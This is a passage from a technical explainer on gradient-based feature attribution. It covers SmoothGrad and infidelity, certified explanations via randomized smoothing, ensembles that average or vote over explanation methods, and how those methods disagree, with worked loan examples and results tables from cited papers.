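| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

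Smoothing never made either measure worse, but it greatly reduced infidelity only on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, explanations became about twice as steady while infidelity barely changed.

Yeh and colleagues also proved a condition under which smoothing must help. If $\Phi_k$ is the smoothed version of an explanation $\Phi$, then

$$\text{infidelity}(\Phi_k)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{average infidelity of }\Phi\text{ nearby}$$

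The constant $C_1$ is small when the model's response to the chosen changes varies little across nearby inputs, relative to the errors of the explanations there. $C_2$ is small when the errors of nearby explanations point in different directions and cancel. The theorem as printed requires $C_1$ to be at most $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, but the fraction is positive only if $C_1$ is below 0.25. For example, if $C_1$ is 0.01, the denominator is 0.8, so smoothing is guaranteed to beat the nearby average only when $C_2$ is below 0.8.

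Their two-feature example shows an error that smoothing can correct. At the point (20, 11.9), the model outputs 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the second feature appears irrelevant. Yet raising that feature by 4 raises the output to 18. Smoothing over a very wide area gives slopes of about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predict the rise of 2.

The ripple shows how the two conclusions are compatible. The table gives the typical error (root mean square over all starting points) from using a slope to predict the effect of a step of a given size.

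| Noise | Range of slopes | Error, step of 0.01 | Error, step of 0.02 | Error, step of 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 to 6 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.263 |
| 0.012 | −3.2 to 5.2 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.233 |
| 0.02 | −2.0 to 4.0 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.141 |

In this table, more noise always improves the prediction for a step of 0.063. For a step of 0.02, a little noise improves it slightly and more makes it worse. For a step of 0.01, all three noise levels make it worse. The distance from the plain gradient grows with the noise in every case. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing on handwritten digits, infidelity likewise first dropped and then climbed, while max-sensitivity kept dropping. Their result is about moderate smoothing, so it is compatible with Tan and Tian's result that smoothing can reduce faithfulness. Before choosing the noise level,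 a developer has to decide how large a change the explanation should predict.

A lower infidelity doesn't necessarily help the reader much, either. In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues put a picture of a bird or frog next to a caption and trained one model to rely on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed whether a model used the picture or the caption. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised the share of correct guesses only from 47% to 50%, which is the level of chance. With an explanation designed to minimize infidelity, 88% of guesses were correct.

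### What smoothing does for retraining stability

None of the training penalties described earlier compares two training runs, but Ye and Farnia did so when they tested smoothing. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' explanations of the same test images. The overlap below is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in either list.

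| Explanation | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 15.8% |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradients, but most of the important pixels still differed between the two networks. When the networks also had different architectures (a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer), smoothing raised the overlap from 2.5% to 6.8%.

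Ye and Farnia also proved that an upper limit on the instability caused by changing one training example shrinks to zero as the noise grows. This is partly trivial, because enough blurring flattens any model with bounded outputs, so all its gradients approach zero and can't differ much. Overlap is a better test because it ignores the size of the scores.

The noise in this experiment was large, with a standard deviation of 15% of the range of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a typical noisy copy is a Euclidean distance of about 58 from the original. An attack that shifts every value by 8 out of 255 brightness levels moves the image by only about 12. The smoothed explanation therefore depends on how the network responds to grainy images unlike the photographs it is usually given.

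Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for debugging a misclassification and more for scientific discovery, much the same distinction that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew.

### Measuring the explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, gave the distance between the deployed model and its substitute a name and a formula. If $f$ is the original model and $\tilde f$ the substitute that an explanation method creates, the explanation gap is

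$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no substitute. For the ripple, averaging the squared difference over all inputs gives 1.9 with noise of 0.02 and 12.5 with noise of 0.1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured this gap indirectly on real networks, because many explanation methods never construct their substitute explicitly. They measured how grainy each explanation is, using its expected frequency. A Fourier transform splits the picture into patterns that vary slowly or quickly from pixel to pixel, and the expected frequency is the average of these patterns' frequencies, weighted by their strength. Their stand-in for the gap is the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the explanation being assessed.

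The table gives that difference, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The first row gives the plain gradient's expected frequency for scale.

| Explanation | Small ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (expected frequency) | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
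| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the expected frequency on the small network and almost none on the transformer. A version of the small network trained with Softplus had no gap, and its expected frequency with the plain gradient was 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU version. But this requires deploying the Softplus network, which brings back the problem of retraining.

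The stand-in is much weaker than the definition. Moving every score in an explanation fifty pixels to the left, wrapping round at the edge, leaves its expected frequency unchanged, although the explanation then highlights the wrong part of the image. This insensitivity to shifts is a serious drawback for judging faithfulness, though Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage. A small value of the stand-in shows only that two explanations are about equally grainy, and they may still disagree about which pixels matter. SmoothGrad doesn't need the stand-in, since its smoothed explanation is the substitute's gradient and can be subtracted directly from the plain gradient.

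### Certified explanations

Smoothing can also give a mathematical guarantee against every small alteration of an input, including ones that no attacker has tried. Earlier certificates of this kind put a limit on how much an explanation as a whole could change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one by one, for any explanation method that scores pixels:

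1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and run the explanation method.
2. Mark the pixels with the top $K$% of scores as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. Repeat many times, and record how often each pixel gets each mark.
4. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy explanations, certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise leave it without a label.

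The certificate covers every alteration of the image whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula comes from the worst case. If a share $p$ of the noisy explanations mark a pixel as important, an alteration of length $r$ can reduce that share to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$. Because $p$ is above $\tau$, the share stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

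The certificate therefore guarantees that most noisy explanations of the altered image will still give the pixel the same mark. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the pixel is guaranteed to keep its certified label, but that doesn't quite follow. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.75 and 76% of the noisy explanations mark a pixel as important. An alteration just inside the radius could reduce the share to about 51%. The pixel would then lose its label, although it couldn't acquire the opposite one. The software also estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only at a confidence level chosen in advance.

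The radius can be small compared with common attacks. With noise of 0.15 and $\tau$ at 0.75, the radius is 0.10. Shifting every pixel value by 8 brightness levels moves an image a distance of 12, more than a hundred times as far. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 extends the radius to 0.35 but leaves more pixels without a label. Adding more noise also extends it, but the explanation then describes the model's behavior on more heavily damaged images.

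Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16. For each method, they measured the share of pixels it could certify, whether the certified pixels fell on the right object in a grid of several images, and how far the model's confidence dropped when they deleted the pixels certified as important. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE gave the best balance. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

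The certificate covers only the map of majority marks. It doesn't cover the model's prediction, the size of any score, or the original explanation of the unaltered image, whose scores may still change completely under a tiny alteration. Nor does it make the explanation faithful, since a method that always highlighted the same corner of the image would have every pixel certified. The deletion test is meant to detect such a method.

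The majority map summarizes how the deployed model's explanations vary around the image. Unlike SmoothGrad's output, it generally isn't the gradient of any blurred model, because the procedure turns scores into marks before combining them. SmoothGrad's output can also be read as describing the deployed model, as its average slope near the input. Whether that makes it acceptable to explain a blurred model depends on what the person asking wants to know.

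## Combining several explanation methods on one model

A bank can also run several explanation methods on its model and merge the results into one explanation, an approach called a method ensemble. This doesn't change the model's weights or decisions, although a method such as SmoothGrad still describes a smoothed version of the model.

Combining methods can also improve security, because an attack designed for one explanation method often fails on another. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) tested this with images altered to make a network misclassify them while the explanation still looked normal. Images designed to preserve the gradient explanation changed it by 0.04 on average. The same images changed CAM, a coarse heatmap related to Grad-CAM, by 0.24, about as much as an ordinary attack that ignores explanations (0.22), so checking both explanations would have made the attack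 easier to notice. Some attacks partly carried over. Images designed to preserve CAM changed another method's heatmaps by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack. The paper suggests using several methods as a defence, but warns that an attacker could target all of them at once.

### Two ways of averaging

Rieger and Hansen proposed two rules for combining heatmaps. The first, AGG-Mean, rescales the scores from each of $J$ methods so that they add up to 1, then averages them pixel by pixel:

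$$\bar E=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}E_j$$

The second, AGG-Var, gives less importance to pixels on which the methods disagree:

$$E_{\text{Var}}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{E_j}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for that pixel, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Rieger and Hansen tried $\epsilon$ values of 1, 10 and 100 times the average $\sigma$, and chose 10 times. With this value, a pixel with average disagreement loses only 1/11 of its score compared with a pixel on which all the methods agree. AGG-Var was therefore almost the same rule as AGG-Mean in their experiments.

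Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, tested rescaling rules that first subtract a method's mean score, and pointed out that this can change a score's sign. If the mean is 0.3, a pixel that supported the prediction with a score of 0.1 ends up at −0.2. They also found that the best rule depended on what they measured, since one gave the most concentrated heatmaps but the least robust ones.

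### What averaging guarantees

To justify averaging the methods' explanations, Rieger and Hansen assumed that each prediction has a true explanation, $\hat E$, and measured a method's error as the squared distance between its explanation and $\hat E$.

1. Split each method's error into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth: $E_j-\hat E=(E_j-\bar E)+(\bar E-\hat E)$.
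2. Square both sides and average over the methods. The cross term is $2(\bar E-\hat E)$ times the average of $E_j-\bar E$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel.
3. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\hat E\|^2}_{\text{members' average error}}=\underbrace{\|\bar E-\hat E\|^2}_{\text{error of the average}}+\underbrace{\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2}_{\text{spread among members}}$$

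The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average score is never larger than the methods' average squared error. It can still be larger than the best method's. Suppose a feature's true score is 1 and three methods give it 1.1, 3 and −2. Their squared errors are 0.01, 4 and 9, which average 4.34. The average score is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09, and the spread accounts for the other 4.25. The average score's squared error is far below 4.34 but nine times that of the first method.

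Adding a bad method can increase the guaranteed improvement while making the average less accurate. If a fourth method gives a score of 9, the spread rises from 4.25 to 16.1, so the average improves on the typical method by much more than before. But the average score moves to 2.775, and its squared error rises from 0.09 to 3.15.

The average of two methods is more accurate than either one only when their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If both methods overstate a feature's importance, the average lies between their estimates and can't be more accurate than the better one.

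Comparing an ensemble with its typical member is a similarly weak test. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined 12 explanation methods on ResNet-18 and reported a faithfulness score of 0.023 for the ensemble, against an average of 0.051 for its members (lower is better). They didn't report the best member's score in that comparison.

### Whether there is one true explanation

The identity holds for any $\hat E$, so it isn't evidence that a true explanation exists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of conditions one prefers an attribution to meet. In the first section's example of a loan set by the smaller of two limits, Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit and SHAP gives it half. Both are exact, so averaging them to give income three quarters of the credit doesn't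 reduce any error.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe explanations as statistics of complicated functions, which researchers must interpret like any other statistic. By that analogy, averaging the results of two explanation methods can be like averaging a country's mean and median income. Both figures are correct, but it is hard to see what their average measures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) raises a practical version of this problem. If a network's explanations seem stable under one heatmap method and unstable under another, a combined score doesn't settle which result should determine whether to deploy the network.

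A narrower assumption is easier to defend. Once someone chooses the input changes whose effects an explanation should predict, some attribution has the lowest infidelity and can serve as $\hat E$ for that purpose.

### Results on five ImageNet networks

Rieger and Hansen tested their rules on five networks that other developers had trained on ImageNet. They divided each photograph into about 300 segments, replaced the segments with uninformative ones in order of importance, and scored how quickly the network's output fell, with higher scores for faster falls. They averaged the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation (a version of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. They also tested LIME but left it out of the average.

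| Network | Best single method | Its score | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | Guided Backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

AGG-Mean beat the best single method on four networks but tied with Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50, so Rieger and Hansen's claim that both rules surpassed every method on every network isn't quite right. The identity doesn't predict these wins, since the score isn't a squared distance from a true explanation. The wins are separate evidence that goes further than the theory. There is also a practical reason to average, because the best single method in the table varied between networks and a developer may not know in advance which one to use.

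The advantage mostly disappeared on small images. AGG-Mean and Guided Backpropagation did about equally well on handwritten digits. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explanations are less uncertain on easier tasks, which leaves less for averaging to correct.

They also compared heatmaps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. On ResNet101, averaging all five methods gave a similarity of 0.63, the same as SmoothGrad alone. Averaging only the two best methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, gave 0.69. On ResNet50, the scores were 0.66 for all five and 0.70 for the best two. Agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but these results show that including weaker methods can lower an average's score.

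### Attacking the average

Averaging limits what an attack on a single member can do. If an altered image changes the explanation from method $j$ by $\Delta E_j$, then

$$\|\Delta\bar E\|\le\frac1J\sum_j\|\Delta E_j\|$$

An attack that moves only one of three heatmaps by 0.9 moves their average by 0.3, but an attack that moves all three by 0.9 in the same direction moves the average by 0.9. The protection from averaging therefore depends on attacks not carrying over from one method to another. When Rieger and Hansen attacked Guided Backpropagation and then explained the altered images with layer-wise relevance propagation, the attack was much less successful.

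Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, also considered an attacker who knows the network's weights and which explanation methods are averaged. The attacker alters a photograph so that its explanation resembles another photograph's. They tested this attack on 100 images with VGG16, a convolutional network, averaging the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The first two columns of numbers show how much closer the attack brought the explanation to its target, so lower values are better for the defender.

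| Explanation attacked | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average (AGG-Mean) resisted the attack best, but an increase of 0.54 in correlation is still a large manipulation. The comparison is also uneven, because the attack on AGG-Mean changed the image about half as much as the attack on the gradient and about an eighth as much as the attack on Guided Backpropagation (last column). Rieger and Hansen count this in favor of averaging, but it could equally mean that the search stopped early and that a longer attack might manipulate the explanation further. A fairer test would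 allow the same amount of change to the image for every method.

In another test, the attacker tried to remove all importance from a square in the middle of the image. The average, AGG-Mean, preserved the most importance in both papers but still lost most of it. In the 2019 paper, it kept 31% of the square's original importance, while single methods kept between 2% and 21%. In the 2020 paper, it kept 14%, while the others kept between 1% and 6%.

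The 2020 paper presents averaging as a defence against companies that alter a model to hide discrimination, but in its experiments the attacker can change only the image. Rieger and Hansen cite work in which changes to a network's weights fooled every explanation method considered. Averaging wouldn't help against such changes. In the loan example, the bank's tax term hides gender from both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, so their average hides it too.

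### Voting on the most important patches

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, asked when combining methods beats the best single method. They ran ten explanation methods, averaged the absolute scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and ranked the patches. Besides simple averaging, they tried four voting rules that treat each method's ranking as a ballot:

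- The **Borda count** gives each patch points for its position on every ballot and adds them up.
- **Reciprocal Rank Fusion** also adds up points, but they fall off steeply after the first few positions.
- The **Schulze method** compares patches two at a time by majority and follows the strongest chains of wins.
- The **Kemeny–Young method** chooses the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots.

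The theoretical case for such rules rests on a noise model. It assumes that there is one correct ranking $\pi^*$ and that each method produces a noisy copy $\pi$ of it, with probability

$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the rankings and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. If the ballots are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the product is $e^{-\gamma\sum_j d(\pi_j,\pi^*)}$ up to a constant. The most likely correct ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance from the ballots. When the distance counts pairwise disagreements, that is exactly the Kemeny–Young ranking.

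Nobody knows the correct ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the ensemble's own ranking in its place. Their filter works as follows:

1. Take the top $n$ explanations and combine them with a voting rule.
2. For each image, measure the distance from each member's ranking to the combined one.
3. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the distances fit the noise model.
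4. Keep the smallest $n$ that passes.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The masking score measures how well the network still classifies images after the top 20 patches are covered. The consistency score compares its predictions before and after masking, whether or not they were correct. A lower value is better for both scores.

| Combination | Masking, all ten methods | Masking, filtered | Consistency, all ten methods | Consistency, filtered |
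|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal Rank Fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The best single method scored 0.34 on both masking and consistency, where lower is better. On masking, every filtered ensemble beat that score and every unfiltered one did worse. On consistency, even the filtered ensembles did worse than the best single method, and filtering made Kemeny–Young slightly worse. On a dataset of skin photographs, the filtered ensembles beat the best single method on both measures, scoring 0.48 to 0.49 on masking, compared with 0.52, and 0.54 to 0.57 on consistency, compared with 0.59.

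Xu and colleagues credit the noise model for the improvement, but much of it might come from the filter dropping the lower-ranked methods. On ImageNet, some of the gain must come from combining the remaining methods, because even perfect selection would only match the best single method's 0.34. The experiment doesn't establish whether those methods need to fit the noise model. A simple average of the same filtered methods would help to settle this, as would an ensemble of equally good methods that fail the test, but the published table includes neither.

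The test has two weaknesses. It measures distances from the ensemble's ranking, so methods that share a mistake can look accurate. The noise model also doesn't imply that the distances follow an exponential curve, because more rankings lie at some distances than at others. With three patches, one ranking has no pairwise disagreements with the correct one, but two rankings have exactly one. If each disagreement multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.6, a distance of one is more likely than a distance of zero (2 × 0.6 = 1.2, against 1). A test against an exponential curve would therefore reject rankings that follow the noise model exactly.

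The independence assumption fails too, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, since all the explanations come from one model. They report that this made little difference, because models trained on separate parts of the data gave much the same results as models trained on the same data. But splitting the data makes the models more independent without changing how the explanation methods work. Eight of the ten methods send signals back through the network, while the other two cover or remove parts of the image, so the vote could mostly reflect what those eight have in common.

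### Choosing the weights

A developer can give weak methods less weight instead of dropping them. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups, uses a weighted average of SHAP and LIME to make the explanations steadier. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) weights methods by their robustness. The weighted and plain averages both did better on infidelity than the single most robust explanation, and the two averages performed similarly when the methods were about equally robust.

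Weighting explanation methods by quality doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will outperform each method alone. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combined SHAP, LIME and Anchor, a rule-based method, with weights based on simplicity, faithfulness and stability. The main aim was to keep the ensemble from being the worst on any of these criteria. SHAP alone had a better average rank for stability than the ensemble on all five datasets, though each average covered only five or ten cases.

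Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, went further and optimized the weights for each prediction. In the example with a true score of 1, giving the first method (1.1) a weight of 0.968 and the third (−2) a weight of 0.032 produces almost exactly 1. Finding those weights requires knowing the true score, so Decker and colleagues chose the weights that did best on a quantity they could measure, such as infidelity.

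In general, they minimize

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\mathbb E\,\|\gamma_1\phi^\omega-\gamma_2\|^2,\qquad \phi^\omega=\sum_i\omega_i\phi^i$$

where the weights $\omega_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. For faithfulness, $\gamma_1$ describes a random alteration of the image and $\gamma_2$ is the measured change in output, which makes $Q$ the infidelity. Their first theorem is a weighted version of the identity above:

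$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_iQ(\phi^i)-\mathbb E\sum_i\omega_i\|\gamma_1(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\|^2$$

By itself, this again only compares the ensemble with its (weighted) average member. With the best possible weights, the ensemble also can't do worse than the best single method on the chosen measure, because giving that method a weight of 1 and the rest 0 is always allowed.

In practice, software has to estimate the weights from a limited number $m$ of random alterations. A second theorem limits how far the estimated weights fall short of the best ones when there are $k$ methods. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

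$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

With the seven methods and 50 alterations that Decker and colleagues used, the square root is 0.79 at 95% confidence. The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any member could make on one alteration, so the limit is at least 3.9 times that error. Since the shortfall can never exceed that error, the theorem gives no useful guarantee with 50 alterations. It would need at least 772.

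The experiments are more convincing because Decker and colleagues evaluated the weights on 200 new alterations. The table shows infidelity (lower is better) on ImageNet. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Model | Best single method | Plain average | Weights chosen for faithfulness | Weights chosen for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.678 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.956 |
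| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.483 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.366 |

The combination with weights chosen for faithfulness beat the best single method on every model, and the plain average never did. In a similar comparison of how much explanations change under small random noise, the plain average did worse than the best single method on four models out of five. These results are less favorable to averaging than Rieger and Hansen's, which used different measures and different sets of methods.

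The improvement may not extend to other measures. On VGG16, weights chosen for faithfulness gave an average sensitivity to noise of 0.644, worse than the plain average (0.596) and Guided Backpropagation alone (0.515). Weights chosen for robustness reduced it to 0.424. But optimizing for robustness alone is risky because it could give all the weight to a method whose heatmap never changes. Decker and colleagues recommend optimizing faithfulness and robustness together by default.

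The best weights also varied widely from image to image, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The robustness calculation uses the same weights for an image and its noisy copies. If a bank recomputed the weights for every applicant, two similar applicants could get different explanations partly because their weights differed, and the robustness guarantee doesn't cover that.

Weighting also cannot correct an error that all the methods share. If the true score is 1 and three methods give 2, 3 and 4, every weighted average lies between 2 and 4, and the most accurate one gives all the weight to the first method. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend combining methods that differ as much as possible.

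## How a combined explanation comes to contradict its parts

Explanation methods that differ most are the most likely to contradict one another, and merging their results can create new contradictions. The combined explanation may contain a claim that appears in none of the individual explanations. It may also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a developer rescales the scores before averaging them.

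### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs rather than by the scores, since 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable.

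Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, which we can illustrate with the refused loan applicant from the first section. Her gradient explanation is 2 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for years in the job, while her SHAP scores for the same features are −2, −6 and 1. The first four measures below use the top two features by absolute size, and the last two use all three features.

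| Measure | What it compares | Gradient and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same position and sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the two rankings match, from −1 to 1 | 1 |
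| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1 |

Both methods rank debt first and income second, but they give income opposite signs. Both signs are correct because the methods measure different things. The gradient is positive because a higher income would raise her score. The SHAP value is negative because her income is below average, which lowered her score compared with the average applicant's.

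Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses sampling), the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained on seven features from COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants.

The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. A linear model shows why, since the first two methods both return its weights, and the other two (with a baseline of zero) both return its weights times the inputs.

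Disagreement was stronger on news text, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. KernelSHAP agreed with the other methods less than LIME did, with an average rank correlation of 0.113 compared with LIME's 0.273. But *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared methods on text summarization and found that LIME was the outlier, with correlations of 0.1 with attention and 0.15 with a gradient-based version of SHAP.

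On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole segments of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features matters, but the two comparisons also involve different methods, so it is hard to tell whether feature size explains the difference.

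*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) found a milder disagreement between SHAP and LIME in a study of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the model had only 17 input columns, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The correlation between the two orderings was 0.43, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was in the pair, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. Many cited a method's theory or how recent it was. Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work,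 seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

### When the methods answer different questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement reveals nothing about the model. Each method makes its own choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline, and which altered inputs to try. Under the paper's "Principle 1", a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. The paper proposes a protocol for checking:

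1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output (a probability or a raw score, for example) and use the same features (pixels or segments, for example).
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no difference that could explain it.

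The applicant's two explanations fail the second check, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant and the gradient doesn't compare her with anyone. The protocol is good at preventing false alarms, but the principle behind it is too strong. In the first section's example of a loan set by the smaller of two limits, Integrated Gradients and SHAP used the same baseline and still disagreed. They would have agreed exactly if the loan had been the sum of one amount based on income and another based on collateral. Their disagreement therefore reveals a property of the model, which is that the effect of one limit depends on the other.

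*GRANITE* (2026) builds on this idea. It traces disagreement to interactions between features and to differences in how methods treat correlated features, and it splits the input space into regions where these have little influence. In the two-limit example, one such region could contain everyone with an income limit below 2 and a collateral limit above 2. The loan there always equals the income limit, so both methods give income all the credit if their baselines also come from that region. The drawback is that the explanation then compares the applicant only with people in her region.

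Averaging scores that measure different properties can produce a number that measures none of them. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) suggests that methods may rank features differently because some capture whether a feature is necessary for a decision and others whether it is sufficient. Suppose a loan applicant has both collateral and a guarantor. One bank lends to anyone with either, so each feature is sufficient but not necessary. Another bank requires both, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Averaging a 0-or-1 score for necessity with a 0-or-1 score for sufficiency gives each feature 0.5 at both banks. The average therefore doesn't distinguish the two lending policies, although either score alone would.

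### Claims that no method makes

If one method gives a feature a score of +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, averaging the scores gives zero. The feature then appears irrelevant in the combined explanation, even though it is important according to both methods.

The refused applicant's explanations do this. Income has scores of 2 and −2, which average to zero. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. If we scale each method's scores so that their absolute values add up to 1, the averages are 0.06 for income, −0.58 for debt and 0.14 for years in the job. Income drops to last place, although both methods put it second.

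The signs also conflict in practice. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, used several methods to explain one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index of 31.3 counted against that prediction according to SHAP, but in favor of it according to LIME and Integrated Gradients. Averaging absolute scores would keep opposing scores from canceling, but it would no longer show the patient whether her body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk.

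Combining rankings instead of scores has its own problem. Suppose three methods rank three features, from most to least important, as follows:

- Method A: income, debt, age
- Method B: debt, age, income
- Method C: age, income, debt

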